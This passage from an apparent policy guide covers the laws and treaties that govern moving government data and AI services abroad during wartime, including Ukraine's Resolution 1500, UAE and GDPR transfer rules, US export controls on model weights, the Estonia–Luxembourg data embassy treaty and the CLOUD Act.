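Ukraine's Resolution 1500, adopted on 30 December 2022, sets out a working approval procedure. It applies under the same wartime law, but a country at peace could use most of its steps:

1. The public body writes to the Security Service of Ukraine with details of the foreign provider. The service must announce its decision within ten working days.
2. If the service approves, the body may sign the contract. It sends copies to the security service and the state communications protection agency within three working days.
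3. The body moves the data. The provider must hold a certificate showing that its information security meets international standards.
4. Within five working days of starting to use the foreign site, the body notifies the communications protection agency and the digital ministry.

Confidential data must be encrypted in transit and in storage. Only the public body and the register's administrator or technical administrator may have access to the keys. In the resolution, "technical administration" also covers the services of a foreign cloud company, so the contract should state whether the provider may hold keys.

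The resolution also exempts some systems from a new security assessment. A system keeps its valid Ukrainian security certificate after the move if it processes data in the same way, its protective software still matches the assessed design and the new provider is certified. A ministry negotiating its own approval should ask for the same exemption. Otherwise, it may be allowed to store its data abroad but not to run the service until assessors have inspected the new site.

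Ten working days is too long to wait for approval once an attack begins, so the ministry needs it beforehand. Accreditation can add another delay. Ukraine's cloud law requires public bodies to choose providers from an official register, although a transitional period runs until 31 December 2026, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*.

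Approval could also cover whole classes of data. The draft cloud strategy from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, proposes classifying information by the harm that its loss or disclosure would cause. The classification would determine the countries and types of cloud in which a public body may keep the information. A ministry could look up where it may keep a new database instead of writing another letter.

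The known terms of the Ukrainian and Emirati permissions are as follows:

| Permission | Date | What may go abroad | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Resolution 263 | 12 March 2022 | Systems of state and local authorities | Wartime measure, partly repealed in December 2022 |
| Ukraine, Law 2130-IX | 15 March 2022, apparently in force from 1 July | State data, backups and working registers | Six months after martial law ends |
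| Ukraine, Resolution 1500 | 30 December 2022 | State data and backups, except secret or restricted information | Six months after martial law ends |
| UAE central bank certificates | Reported 10 March 2026 | Some bank data | Short-term, no date reported |
| UAE Cybersecurity Council allowance | Reported 7 April 2026, not officially confirmed | "Certain datasets" | Temporary, no date reported |

### One system, several permissions

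Hadef & Partners, an Emirati law firm, sorts the UAE's rules by type of data. Its summary is not a substitute for the laws themselves, and it warns that some local standards are not public. The main restrictions are:

| Type of data | Rule on leaving the UAE | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Health, federal law | Forbidden unless a 2021 ministerial decision provides an exception | Fine of AED 500,000 to 700,000 (about $136,000 to $191,000) for whoever breaks the rule |
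| Health, Abu Dhabi licence holders | Forbidden for all copies, even encrypted or anonymised ones | Regulatory liability for the licence holder, usually a damages claim against its supplier |
| Health, Dubai licence holders | Needs a federal exception and the Dubai Health Authority's approval | Federal fine may also apply |
| Financial | Licensed institutions must keep consumer and transaction data in the country | Regulatory liability for the institution, usually a damages claim against its supplier |
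| Government | Dubai rules require local storage, and other emirates' authorities expect it for sensitive data | Possible personal criminal liability for moving classified data without authorisation |
| Personal | Allowed under data protection law, typically to a country with adequate protection | Regulatory action |

If the ministry were in Abu Dhabi, one emergency call could fall under several rows. The caller's name and address are personal data, a description of chest pain is health data, and the record as a whole may be government data. Permission under data protection law would not lift the restriction on health data. If an ambulance operator with an Abu Dhabi health licence supplied part of the record, that part could not leave even with the names removed.

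Hadef & Partners recommends separating data by type so that each part can follow its own recovery plan. The ministry could, for example, send hospital addresses and road maps abroad while it seeks permission for medical histories. This works only if the service can run without the missing data, and a model that sorts calls by symptoms would be of little use without symptom data.

The federal health fine also affects what a provider will agree to. A hospital might pay AED 700,000 to save its records, but the provider can be fined too, and Hadef & Partners notes that UAE law generally does not let one party indemnify another against the fine. The provider will therefore want to see the permission itself rather than rely on the hospital's promise to cover any penalty.

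These rules do not list model weights as a separate type of data. But Abu Dhabi's standard covers copies of health information "in any form", and a model trained on patient calls may have memorised parts of them. The regulator might apply the standard to such a model, so the ministry should ask about the weights when it asks about the records.

### Personal data in the EU

Article 1 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds. If the ministry is in Poland, it can therefore copy its call records to Frankfurt without a transfer permit. Regulation 2018/1807 bars national localisation rules for non-personal data unless public security justifies them. A government could cite public security for defence files, and the GDPR does not cover national security activities, so the ministry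 still has to check Polish law.

To send personal data outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the ministry needs a legal basis under Chapter V of the GDPR. An adequacy decision is the simplest. Without one, organisations most often use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. The parties can sign these quickly, but since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment in 2020, the exporter must also check whether the receiving country's laws would undermine them. That may require advice from a foreign law firm, so the ministry should complete the check before a crisis. Public authorities can also rely on a binding agreement with an authority in the receiving country, which may suit two allied governments better.

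Article 49 allows transfers in special situations, but it would help the ministry less during an attack than it appears to. Public authorities exercising their public powers cannot use its exceptions for consent, contracts or an organisation's compelling legitimate interests. The vital interests exception applies when someone's life or health is at stake and the person concerned cannot give consent. It could justify sending an unconscious patient's record to a foreign hospital, but probably not copying the records of everyone who has ever called an ambulance.

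That leaves the exception for important reasons of public interest, which must be recognised in EU or national law. Keeping an emergency service running would likely qualify. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in 2018 that organisations should interpret the exceptions narrowly and not let them become the rule. The ministry could therefore use Article 49 for an unplanned move, but it needs another basis for its permanent standby copy, which it updates every second.

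The GDPR also gives the ministry reasons to keep such a copy. Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, including the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after a physical or technical incident. Accidental loss or destruction of personal data counts as a data breach, as theft does. A data protection authority could therefore criticise a ministry that lost all its records because it had kept every copy in one city.

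### Why the provider needs standing instructions

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a cloud provider acting as a processor may handle personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, including when transferring it outside the EU, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. A move within the EU, such as from Warsaw to Frankfurt, also requires these instructions, though it needs no transfer permit. A provider that decides for itself the purposes and means of processing takes on the legal responsibilities of a controller, the party that normally makes those decisions. An unlawful transfer outside the EU can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

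Other countries are moving in the same direction. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes changes in the UAE, apparently in the Dubai financial centre's own data law, that make processors directly liable for acting outside a customer's instructions. A provider with the engineers and storage to move a ministry's data may therefore do nothing if it cannot reach anyone at the ministry to give the instruction.

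Standing instructions solve this if the ministry writes them in enough detail. They should identify the data, the receiving regions, the legal basis for any transfer outside the EU and the people who can order the move. They should also cover what happens if none of those people can be reached. For instance, the ministry might instruct the provider to copy the live records to Frankfurt if the government has issued an air-raid warning for the region and two listed officials have not answered within 15 minutes. The provider would then be following an instruction the ministry had already given.

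The instructions can be in electronic form, so the ministry can sign them and store them with its contract. It should also add the possible transfer to its privacy notice and records of processing.

### Government and defence data

Defence contracts often have their own rules about where data can be kept. In the United States, a standard clause for Defense Department cloud contracts, DFARS 252.239-7010, requires contractors to keep government data within the country or its outlying areas, such as Guam, unless the data is physically located on the department's own premises. A contractor may use another location only after the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, notifies it in writing.

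Before that notification can be issued, an authorising official, who is responsible for accepting the system's security risks, has to approve the foreign location. A telephone call from a general or an email from the engineer who runs the system would not satisfy the clause. A contractor planning for a crisis should ask in advance for a conditional notification that lists the foreign site and the event that allows its use. The US government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025, so the contractor should work from the version in its own contract.

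The American clause shows how a government can write an exception to a general ban into an ordinary contract without repealing the ban. However, it may fail in a relocation because two officials must act and either may be unreachable. The ministry could adopt the same approach but give each official a deputy in another city.

### Export controls on models and technical data

Sending a model abroad can count as an export even if the ministry keeps full control of it. In January 2025 the United States published the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

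The department promised a replacement and, on the same day, issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train models for Chinese military purposes, and the diversion of chips through third countries. By early 2026 it had not introduced another general licensing rule for model weights. Other controls still apply, including sanctions and restrictions on exports for weapons programmes. Anyone planning to move a frontier model under American jurisdiction should check the current control list and get the department's position in writing, because an announcement that it will not enforce a rule gives less protection than a repeal.

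The ministry's call-sorting model is unlikely to come near the 2025 threshold. If the ministry started with a model whose weights anyone can download, American export rules generally do not cover those weights. The version it trained further on its own calls is unpublished, so it needs a separate check, though sending it to an allied country would probably not require a licence. A defence ministry has more reason to worry, because a model trained on missile drawings might reproduce controlled technical data. The cautious course is to give that model's weights the same classification as the drawings.

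Under American rules for both dual-use and military technology, storing unclassified technical data abroad does not count as an export if the data stays encrypted from end to end and the encryption meets certain technical standards. Only the sender and the intended recipient may have the means to decrypt the data, so the cloud provider must not hold the keys. The sender must also not deliberately store the data in Russia or in countries under an American arms embargo.

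This exemption suits a backup much better than a running service. To answer calls, a server abroad has to decrypt the weights and load them into memory. The weights are then no longer encrypted end to end, so the exemption probably stops applying. Giving the keys to someone abroad can also require authorisation. The ministry may therefore need a licence when it starts the service, even if it needs none for its stored copy, so it should apply for permission to run the model as well as to store it.

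The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) controls electronic transfers of listed software and technology out of the Union. It does not list AI model weights as a separate category, and it has no encryption exemption like the American one. Most transfers between member states need no licence, but transfers of the most sensitive items do. Equipment can also need approval. A Ukrainian body that physically moves a system abroad under Resolution 1500 must obtain permission for the temporary export of any encryption modules in it that count as dual-use goods.

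### The case for and against keeping data at home

A government has good reasons to keep data on its own territory. Foreign police and courts find it harder to reach data there, although a foreign provider may still be subject to orders from its home government. Domestic supervisors can inspect the building, question staff and enforce a decision the same day. The UAE's central bank has gone further by launching a "sovereign financial cloud" with Core42, an Emirati cloud company. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud and data*, the cloud builds supervisors' access into the infrastructure that financial firms use.

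A supervisor with this kind of access can read a failed bank's accounts without asking a foreign court for help. A waiver that sent the only copy abroad would remove that benefit. The objection to localisation is strongest when the law forbids any foreign copy, because every backup must then stay within reach of the same attack. In Bahrain in 2026, spreading data across several data centres within the country did not save it.

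According to Antena 3, Balashov said that the invasion of Ukraine had shown the government's data centre to be a potential target, and that moving data out of the danger zone was one of the best and cheapest ways to protect it. But Ukraine keeps important backups at home. Departments that store data abroad have to document how quickly they could restore their systems from those backups if the connection failed.

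Aletihad's *Hamdan bin Zayed receives UAE Cyber Security Council delegation* (2026) reports that the UAE has meanwhile established backup data centres for its National Cloud at home, in Al Dhafra in the west of Abu Dhabi emirate. They should help if an attack destroys a single site elsewhere in the country, but they offer less protection in a long war with an enemy whose missiles and drones can reach the whole country.

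For most public records, a better rule would require a complete, up-to-date copy at home and allow an encrypted one in an approved country. Supervisors could inspect the domestic copy, and the foreign one would survive the loss of the territory. A complete ban on foreign copies can still make sense for files that a government would rather lose than risk disclosing, such as the identities of intelligence sources.

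If a law lets data leave only after the government declares an emergency, the ministry cannot start copying until then. Its recordings would take days to transfer, and it could not have rehearsed the move with real data. The ministry should therefore ask for permission to keep an encrypted copy abroad at all times, and for a second permission to decrypt the copy and run the service there during drills and emergencies.

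### The permission file

The ministry should collect the evidence for all of this in one file that a duty officer can use without a lawyer:

| Document | What it should contain | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Data map | The types of data in each store, the law that restricts each type and the office that can permit a move | When the service or the law changes |
| Permissions | Signed copies giving the countries, cloud regions, permitted uses, start conditions, expiry and return date | Six months before expiry |
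| Draft emergency orders | Text ready for signature, for restrictions that the authorities will lift only in a crisis | After a change of government or law |
| Transfer documents | The adequacy decision, government agreement or signed standard clauses, with the assessment of the receiving country's law where needed | When that country's law changes |
| Standing instructions | What the provider must move, where, on whose order, and what to do if nobody answers | When staff or regions change |
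| Provider documents | Security certificate, data centre addresses, approved sub-processors and any accreditation | Every year |
| Export and licence documents | Classification of weights, technical data and encryption equipment, any export licences, and consent from owners of licensed software or content | With each new model version |
| Notices | Prepared letters to regulators, with deadlines and contact details | At each drill |

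Each permission should use the same names for systems and regions as the contract. If the regulator has approved "backup storage in Germany" and the contract provides for "operation in the EU", the provider may reasonably refuse to start the service in Frankfurt, or to move it to Ireland when Frankfurt is full. The ministry should ask the regulator to approve its second-choice country at the same time as the first.

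A draft order has no legal effect until someone signs it, so the file should identify the official with the power to sign, at least two deputies and the law that lets the deputies act. It should also explain how an order takes effect. Ukraine's wartime law could not take effect until it was published. A ministry whose law has the same requirement needs a way to publish an order at night, even if the government printer is closed or its website is down.

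During the annual drill, staff should call the regulator's emergency number, have a deputy sign a test order and send it to the provider's legal contact. The provider should confirm in writing that it would act on the real order. If its lawyers ask for another document, the ministry can obtain it and add it to the file before the next drill.

The file should also set out how the data will be brought back. Permission may end on a fixed date or a certain number of months after the emergency, and the ministry has to restore the domestic service, check the records and delete the foreign copies before then. If it still has no safe data centre at home, it needs an extension. Preparing the application in advance, and submitting it well before the permission expires, is safer than relying on the regulator to grant an extension unprompted.

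One complete copy of the file should be in the receiving country, for example at the ministry's embassy, and another with the provider's legal team. The duty officer also needs a printed copy, because the ministry's document system may be running in the region the ministry is moving its workloads out of.

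## Choosing the receiving country and settling whose law applies there

Most documents in the permission file name a receiving country, so the ministry has to choose one before it can complete the file. The choice affects how likely the copy is to survive the crisis. It also determines which courts and police can access the data, unless the two governments have agreed on special rules.

### Ranking the destinations

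Kong's move from the UAE to Bahrain gained it only about a month, which shows why distance is a poor measure of safety. Iran had weapons that could reach both countries and, because both host American forces, much the same reason to use them. For each candidate country, the ministry should therefore ask defence staff what weapons the enemy could fire at it and why the enemy might do so. A friendly country may be a target because it supplies the ministry's own army.

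To judge legal compatibility, the ministry needs to know whether it may send the data to the host country, whether a court there would enforce its contract with the provider, and what the host's police and emergency laws would allow the authorities to do to a server.

Two sites in different countries can depend on the same network cable, which is easy to overlook. Distance also adds delay. *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), a guide for governments from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, notes that backups tolerate long distances better than live services do. It suggests starting with nearby partners or existing alliances if a service has to keep running.

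Political reliability is the hardest to judge. The Tony Blair Institute recommends considering a host's legal system, the stability of its institutions and its exposure to outside pressure. It also warns that in an ordinary trade dispute, a host might use regulatory delays or compliance checks to make access slower or more expensive without cutting it off. Hosts also take a risk, because an attacker may threaten them for keeping another state's systems running, and their allies' defence guarantees do not automatically cover foreign data on their soil.

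The ministry needs a willing host government only if it wants a treaty, since anyone can rent machines in a commercial region. Few governments have offered such a treaty. Estonia wanted a host in Europe and found two countries open to the idea, according to ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*. India has shown interest in hosting, and Mint's *India in talks for data embassies, UAE first in queue* described India's talks with the UAE as advanced, citing unnamed people.

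It is safer to first reject any country that faces the same threat or cannot lawfully receive the data, and then rank the rest. Adding up scores for all these factors can mislead, because a fast network could offset a high risk of missile attack.

### Two candidates for one service

Suppose the ministry is in Warsaw, fears an attack from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and wants a running copy of its call-sorting service abroad. Its cloud provider has regions in Frankfurt and Madrid. The distances below are measured in a straight line, and the delays assume that light travels through 200 km of fibre per millisecond.

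| | Frankfurt, Germany | Madrid, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Kaliningrad | About 950 km | About 2,400 km |
| Distance from Warsaw | About 890 km | About 2,290 km |
| Shortest possible round trip from Warsaw | 9 milliseconds | 23 milliseconds |
| Network route from Poland | Across a shared land border | Mostly through Germany and France |
| Rules on sending personal data | GDPR, no transfer permit | GDPR, no transfer permit |
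| Alliances | EU and NATO | EU and NATO |
| Known weakness | Germany is a supply route for NATO forces moving east | Nationwide blackout on 28 April 2025 |

Frankfurt is beyond the roughly 500 km range of the Iskander missiles that Russia keeps in Kaliningrad, but longer-range cruise missiles could reach it. Madrid is much harder to hit. Neither the law nor network delay is a reason to choose one city over the other. If the model takes a second to sort a call, nobody will notice another 14 milliseconds. Delay would matter more if the database had to wait for confirmation from Madrid after every change, but it doesn't have to, because the ministry can accept losing a few seconds of records.

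Frankfurt's main advantage over Madrid is its network route. An attack that cut the lines through Germany could disconnect Warsaw from Madrid even if Madrid were undamaged. The ministry can reduce this risk by buying a second line that avoids Germany, for example through Scandinavia and under the North Sea.

If the ministry is planning for a war, Madrid is the better place for the running copy, with an encrypted backup in Frankfurt. Before signing, the ministry should ask how long the Madrid data centres can run on their own generators. A ministry that worries mainly about sabotage or a fire at home could sensibly put the running copy in Frankfurt and the backup in Madrid, since Frankfurt is easier to reach and would be in little danger.

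### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement

In either city, a commercial region would leave the ministry's servers subject to the host country's authorities. A data embassy limits those authorities' powers by treaty. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the best-known such treaty on 20 June 2017. Its full text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament.

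The Luxembourg government explains in its commentary that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, told ITPro that the Vienna rules do not directly address such sites, so the two states had to write their own conditions.

**Articles 1 and 2** define the terms and deal with access and cost. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in working order and lets Estonia's authorised representative in. Estonia pays rent on terms that the two countries' technical authorities settle separately. The agreement covers equipment and software licences that Estonia owns, so the same wording might not cover chips that an AI service rents from a cloud provider.

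**Article 3** makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg's police, courts, army and officials may not enter without the Estonian representative's approval, and nobody may search or seize the premises. The agreement presumes approval if there is a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action.

Article 4 obliges Luxembourg to give the site the same level of protection against intrusion and damage that it gives itself. In its commentary, the government promises physical security to NATO standards, but the article does not mention NATO. Estonia would probably have to base any complaint on the article rather than the commentary.

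Article 5 of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg gives Estonia's equipment and licences immunity from every form of legal process. A company that won a lawsuit against Estonia could not have a bailiff seize the servers to settle the debt. The agreement gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could arrest an Estonian technician as it could any other visitor.

Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores at the Luxembourg site as state archives, which nobody may search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them. If force majeure interrupts communications, the site gets the same priority as diplomatic missions. Priority does not guarantee a working connection, since Luxembourg does not control cables in other countries.

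**Article 7** forbids any use that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law.

Article 8 places the agreement under international and EU law, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's law. It does not list Estonian law. If negotiation fails, three arbitrators decide the dispute. Each state has two months to appoint one, and those two choose the president. If the appointments are incomplete after three months, either state may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them. The tribunal's decision is final, and the two states normally share the costs. This procedure is reasonable for a dispute about rent, but a ministry locked out during an attack could not wait three months for a tribunal to form.

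Under **Articles 9 and 10**, the states can amend the agreement only in writing, and either can terminate it with 24 months' notice. AWS's standard contract, by contrast, can end after 30 days.

Article 10 also covers the case where Estonia no longer has a functioning government. If nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative after termination, Luxembourg must protect the data as it would its own archives and hand it over only to a legal representative of Estonia. An occupying power could claim to be that representative. The agreement has no test for choosing between rival claimants, so the outcome would depend heavily on whom Luxembourg recognised.

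### How the Estonian site works now

The two governments planned to open the site in early 2018. It began as a store for ten critical datasets. In 2026 Estonia added a live government cloud, so its agencies can now run services in Luxembourg as well as keep copies there. A planned third stage is a long-term archive that people could still read in several decades, when today's technology may be obsolete.

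Allan Allmere, who advises Estonia's justice and digital ministry on the project, described the backup procedure to ITPro. Each ministry is responsible for its own data. It prepares a full backup, assuming that other people may have to rebuild the system from it, then encrypts the backup and sends it over a private connection. The ministry can download the copy at any time and must test restoring it every year.

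Nobody can alter or delete what is already stored. According to Antena 3, Allmere told Politico that an official held at gunpoint could not erase the copy in Luxembourg, and neither could an invader who had captured the data centres in Estonia. This protects the backups from their owner as well as their host, which a treaty alone cannot do. Errors also stay in the stored copy, so staff need to know which version is sound.

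Luxembourg also offered data centres with a Tier IV rating, the highest for tolerating equipment failures, and a location 1,600 km from Estonia. Xavier Bettel, Luxembourg's deputy prime minister, says the country hosts data embassies for its reputation and its appeal to companies, not for the money. He also says it hosts other countries that prefer confidentiality or are still completing their agreements, so these arrangements may be more common than the known cases suggest.

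No public evidence shows how the protections would hold up if an enemy put pressure on Luxembourg. The Tony Blair Institute considers backup abroad well established but live operation less tested. Estonia's annual restoration tests show that its ministries can recover their data, but not whether Luxembourg would resist a threat.

### Monaco's agreement and Ukraine's plan

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. It has a stronger geographical reason than Estonia because it covers only about two square kilometres, so any second data centre at home would be close to the first. The Tony Blair Institute describes Monaco's version as more limited than Estonia's and sees it as a sign that other small or highly digital states could copy the model.

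Ukraine wants a data centre abroad with a status like an embassy's. Vitalii Balashov, the deputy digital minister, described the plan in an interview with the news agency Interfax-Ukraine that other outlets reported in October 2026. According to Finance.ua, he said that the status would better protect equipment and communication channels, but that Ukrainian law would not apply on the site.

An embassy stands on the host country's territory, and the host's law generally applies there, but the host's officials are not allowed to enter to enforce it. Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia applies the same arrangement to a data embassy, and Ukraine is asking for it too. Descriptions of a data embassy as a place under the guest country's laws can therefore be misleading.

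The plan is less advanced than some reports suggest. UA.News' *Ukraine plans to establish a data center abroad to protect government data* quotes Balashov as saying the initiative "is already being implemented". But the digital ministry told Ekonomichna Pravda, in *Україна готує довгострокову модель зберігання частини державних даних за кордоном*, that it had not chosen a country or decided whether to rent capacity or install its own equipment. Implementation so far seems to consist mainly of talks with Luxembourg and other governments.

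The Ukrainian government has good reason to hurry. Morymukh reports in *Україна розглядає можливість розміщення державного дата-центру за кордоном* that Russian attacks damaged several data centres in Kyiv in September 2026 and completely shut down a site belonging to the company Parkovy. Balashov named Parkovy as a possible supplier of backup storage abroad. The shutdown doesn't necessarily rule Parkovy out, but Ukraine should check that any service the company provides abroad can run without its systems in Ukraine.

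Ukraine will still keep a copy of all state data at home and wants to spread its systems over several providers. The digital ministry says a current resolution lets some data stay in foreign clouds after the war. That is hard to reconcile with the six-month limit in Law 2130-IX, so public bodies should ask which rule prevails before they plan a permanent site abroad.

### What the host can do in a commercial region

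A ministry that rents machines in an ordinary cloud region has no agreement like Estonia's. The host country's police can get a warrant for the building, and its courts can order the provider to preserve or produce data. In 2019 Patrick Houtsch, who ran Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews that Estonia could have used a public cloud but would not have had the same guarantees about the protection and location of its information.

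Authorities outside the receiving country may also be able to demand data. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in most member states to order a provider in another member state to produce evidence for a criminal case. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. If the provider runs a system for a public authority, however, only authorities in that body's own country may use the regulation to request its data. A Polish ministry would therefore have some protection against French orders that a Polish company would lack. Spanish police could still use Spanish law to obtain data from a server in Madrid.

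Governments also gain powers in an emergency. German law, for instance, allows the federal government to restrict electricity use when the energy supply is in serious danger. Even a friendly host might cause an outage because it needs the power for its own hospitals. The provider would have to obey, and its force majeure clause might excuse it from compensating the ministry.

A foreign ministry could argue that international law bars the seizure of state property used for public purposes. This argument helps most with equipment the ministry owns. In a commercial region, the provider owns the servers, and a judge would need time to decide whether the protection extends to data on them.

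### The US CLOUD Act

The location of the servers determines which local law applies. A provider must also obey the law of its home country, even when a customer moves from the provider's Warsaw region to its Madrid region. The best-known example of such a home-country law is the American CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018.

The US CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Dublin. American investigators had obtained a warrant requiring Microsoft to hand them over, and Microsoft argued that the warrant did not reach data in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016, but Congress passed the act while the case was before the Supreme Court. Providers under American jurisdiction must now produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. These providers can include European companies that do enough business in the United States.

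Investigators still need the legal order that American law requires for the data, which is generally a judge's warrant for the content of messages. The provider can challenge an order, and the Act gives it a specific procedure for doing so if the customer is not American and compliance could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. In other cases, a judge may weigh the conflict with foreign law but can still enforce the order.

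Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court order is not enough by itself to justify handing over personal data unless it rests on an international agreement. A provider may therefore have to choose which country's law to break, and its customer may learn of the choice late or not at all.

The dispute has become diplomatic. Satter reports in *Rubio weist US-Diplomaten zur Verteidigung von Datengesetz an* (2026) that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a 23 November cable to defend the Act. Rubio objected to France's SecNumCloud certificate and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which he said shut out American companies. He wanted diplomats to raise the matter by 19 December. French officials replied that SecNumCloud was meant to stop anyone from seizing European cloud data outside a European legal framework.

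According to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech*, the cable stressed judicial review and contrasted the American rules with Chinese law, which it said offers no effective appeal. Those safeguards are real, but an American judge applies them under American law, so they will not satisfy a foreign ministry that wants its own courts to make the final decision.

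The Dutch government acted on this concern without any public evidence of misuse. It blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch provider that supports the national login system DigiD, and reaffirmed the decision on 13 October 2026. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* values the deal at about €100 million and notes that proceedings continue. If the deal had gone through, DigiD's servers could have stayed where they were while an American parent company gained control of Solvinity.

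A data embassy would not solve this problem by itself. If the ministry put racks managed by an American provider in a protected room in Luxembourg, local police could not enter, but an American court could still order the provider to produce any data it controlled. Estonia largely avoids this problem by owning its equipment and using space that the Luxembourg state provides.

### What customer-held keys prevent

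Encryption protects stored data from both the Spanish and American governments if only the customer holds the keys. If Spanish police seized the ministry's disks in Madrid, they could not read them. Under an American order, the provider could hand over only the same unreadable files, and the CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt them. Investigators might still learn how much data the ministry stores and when staff use it.

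ITPro quotes Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, who recommends keeping the encryption keys strictly within the home country, so that the host stores the data but only the owner can decrypt it. This works for a backup in peacetime, but an evacuation calls for a second key abroad. If the ministry keeps that key in a third country, no single foreign government can seize both the data and the key.

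Encryption protects a running AI service much less than it protects stored data, because the server normally works with decrypted weights and calls. Whoever controls the machine could in principle copy the contents of its memory, and a court could try to make the provider do so. Some processors make copying harder by keeping data in memory encrypted and decrypting it only inside the chip, but researchers with physical access have broken several such designs.

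For this reason, the live cloud Estonia has added in Luxembourg depends more heavily than its stored backups on Luxembourg's promise not to enter the server room. Estonia could keep the backups unreadable to everyone on the site.

Encryption keys also don't keep a service available. A host can cut the power, block the network or remove the machines without decrypting any files. The ministry's records would remain secret, but dispatchers would have to go back to sorting calls by hand.

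### Laws that keep foreign data under foreign law

Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have instead tried writing the protection into their own legislation. Bahrain's Legislative Decree 56 of 2018 places data that foreign customers keep in Bahraini data centres under the law and courts of the customer's own country. The decree covers companies as well as individuals. A customer should first confirm that Bahrain applies the decree to its country.

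The decree apparently remained in force in 2026, but a foreign company with full legal rights over its records in AWS's Bahrain region could still have lost those records in the attacks.

Saudi Arabia's Global AI Hub Law is still a draft as far as any confirmed report shows. The country's communications regulator published it for consultation in April 2025, with three models:

- In a private hub, a foreign government runs its own data centre under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and its own law applies there.
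- In an extended hub, a company operates the data centre, also under an agreement between the two governments.
- In a virtual hub, a commercial provider serves customers whose data stays under the law of an approved foreign country, and Saudi courts help to carry out that country's orders.

Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that the Saudi law had not been enacted as of 21 January 2026. Until Saudi Arabia publishes a final version, a customer cannot rely on any of the three models. Even then, a bank in Dubai would have to consider whether a neighbouring country that also hosts American forces was far enough from the same war.

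### What a private company can obtain

A company cannot sign a treaty, and the immunities in Estonia's agreement belong to the Estonian state. They cover what the state itself stores on the site, so an Estonian bank could not obtain them by renting a nearby server rack.

Governments could write a wider agreement in which the state keeps copies of the records of important banks and hospitals as part of its own archives. The host would have reason to object, because if nobody may search or seize those records, a bank could use the site to keep evidence from investigators or creditors. A limited version might work if the immunity covered only a duplicate and the original remained open to the courts at home.

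Bahrain's decree is the closest existing equivalent for a company, and the Saudi virtual hub would be another if it became law. Both rely on domestic legislation, which the host country can change without asking the customer. A treaty is harder to abandon, at least if its notice period is as long as Estonia's.

Some providers use the word "embassy" for a commercial service. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, began offering "digital embassies" to foreign governments less than six weeks before the first strikes on the UAE, and Oracle has discussed something similar with Gulf customers. A provider can promise to keep data separate and to contest orders, but it cannot give a customer immunity from the police, so any buyer should ask to see the law or treaty that grants it.

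Without one, a company must rely on practical precautions. Nieto suggests keeping an encrypted copy of the database in a stable foreign region and the keys on the company's own premises or with a neutral third party. Allmere advises against relying on a single location or provider, and against using services that only one provider offers, which make it harder to leave. He told ITPro that three American companies hold 71% of Europe's cloud market, so two providers may still be subject to the same home government.

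A company that follows this advice can make its stored records unreadable to the host country and keep another copy beyond that country's reach. If the host country seizes its running service, the company can sue, and in much of Europe it could argue that the seizure violated its property rights. It might eventually win compensation, but it would need the second site long before the court ruled.

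## Reserving computing capacity abroad

The ministry in Warsaw has chosen Madrid for its running copy and may already have permission to use it, but it can't sort calls there without machines. An AI service needs accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia, though Google and AWS also design their own accelerators. A cloud region can have thousands of ordinary servers free but no suitable accelerators.

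### Why accelerators run short in a crisis

Accelerators are expensive and often scarce even in peacetime. In January 2026 AWS raised the price of Capacity Blocks, its advance bookings for accelerators, in every region that offers them, according to InfoQ (2026). ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that the hourly rate for one type of machine in Northern California rose 15%, from $43.26 to $49.75. Redress Compliance's *AWS raised EC2 Capacity Blocks 15 percent in January 2026* (2026) reports a further 20% rise in July. Redress Compliance sells advice on AWS contracts, so the July figure is worth checking against AWS's own price list.

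Two sources give more direct evidence of shortages than higher prices, which do not prove that machines are unavailable. *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts*, a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that customers increasingly run into limits on specialised processors and on capacity in particular regions. *Designing for Certainty* (Bandapati, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, says that the cloud as a whole is not running out of hardware, but that strain appears in specific regions, zones and machine types. A local shortage could easily stop the ministry, which needs one type of machine in one city.

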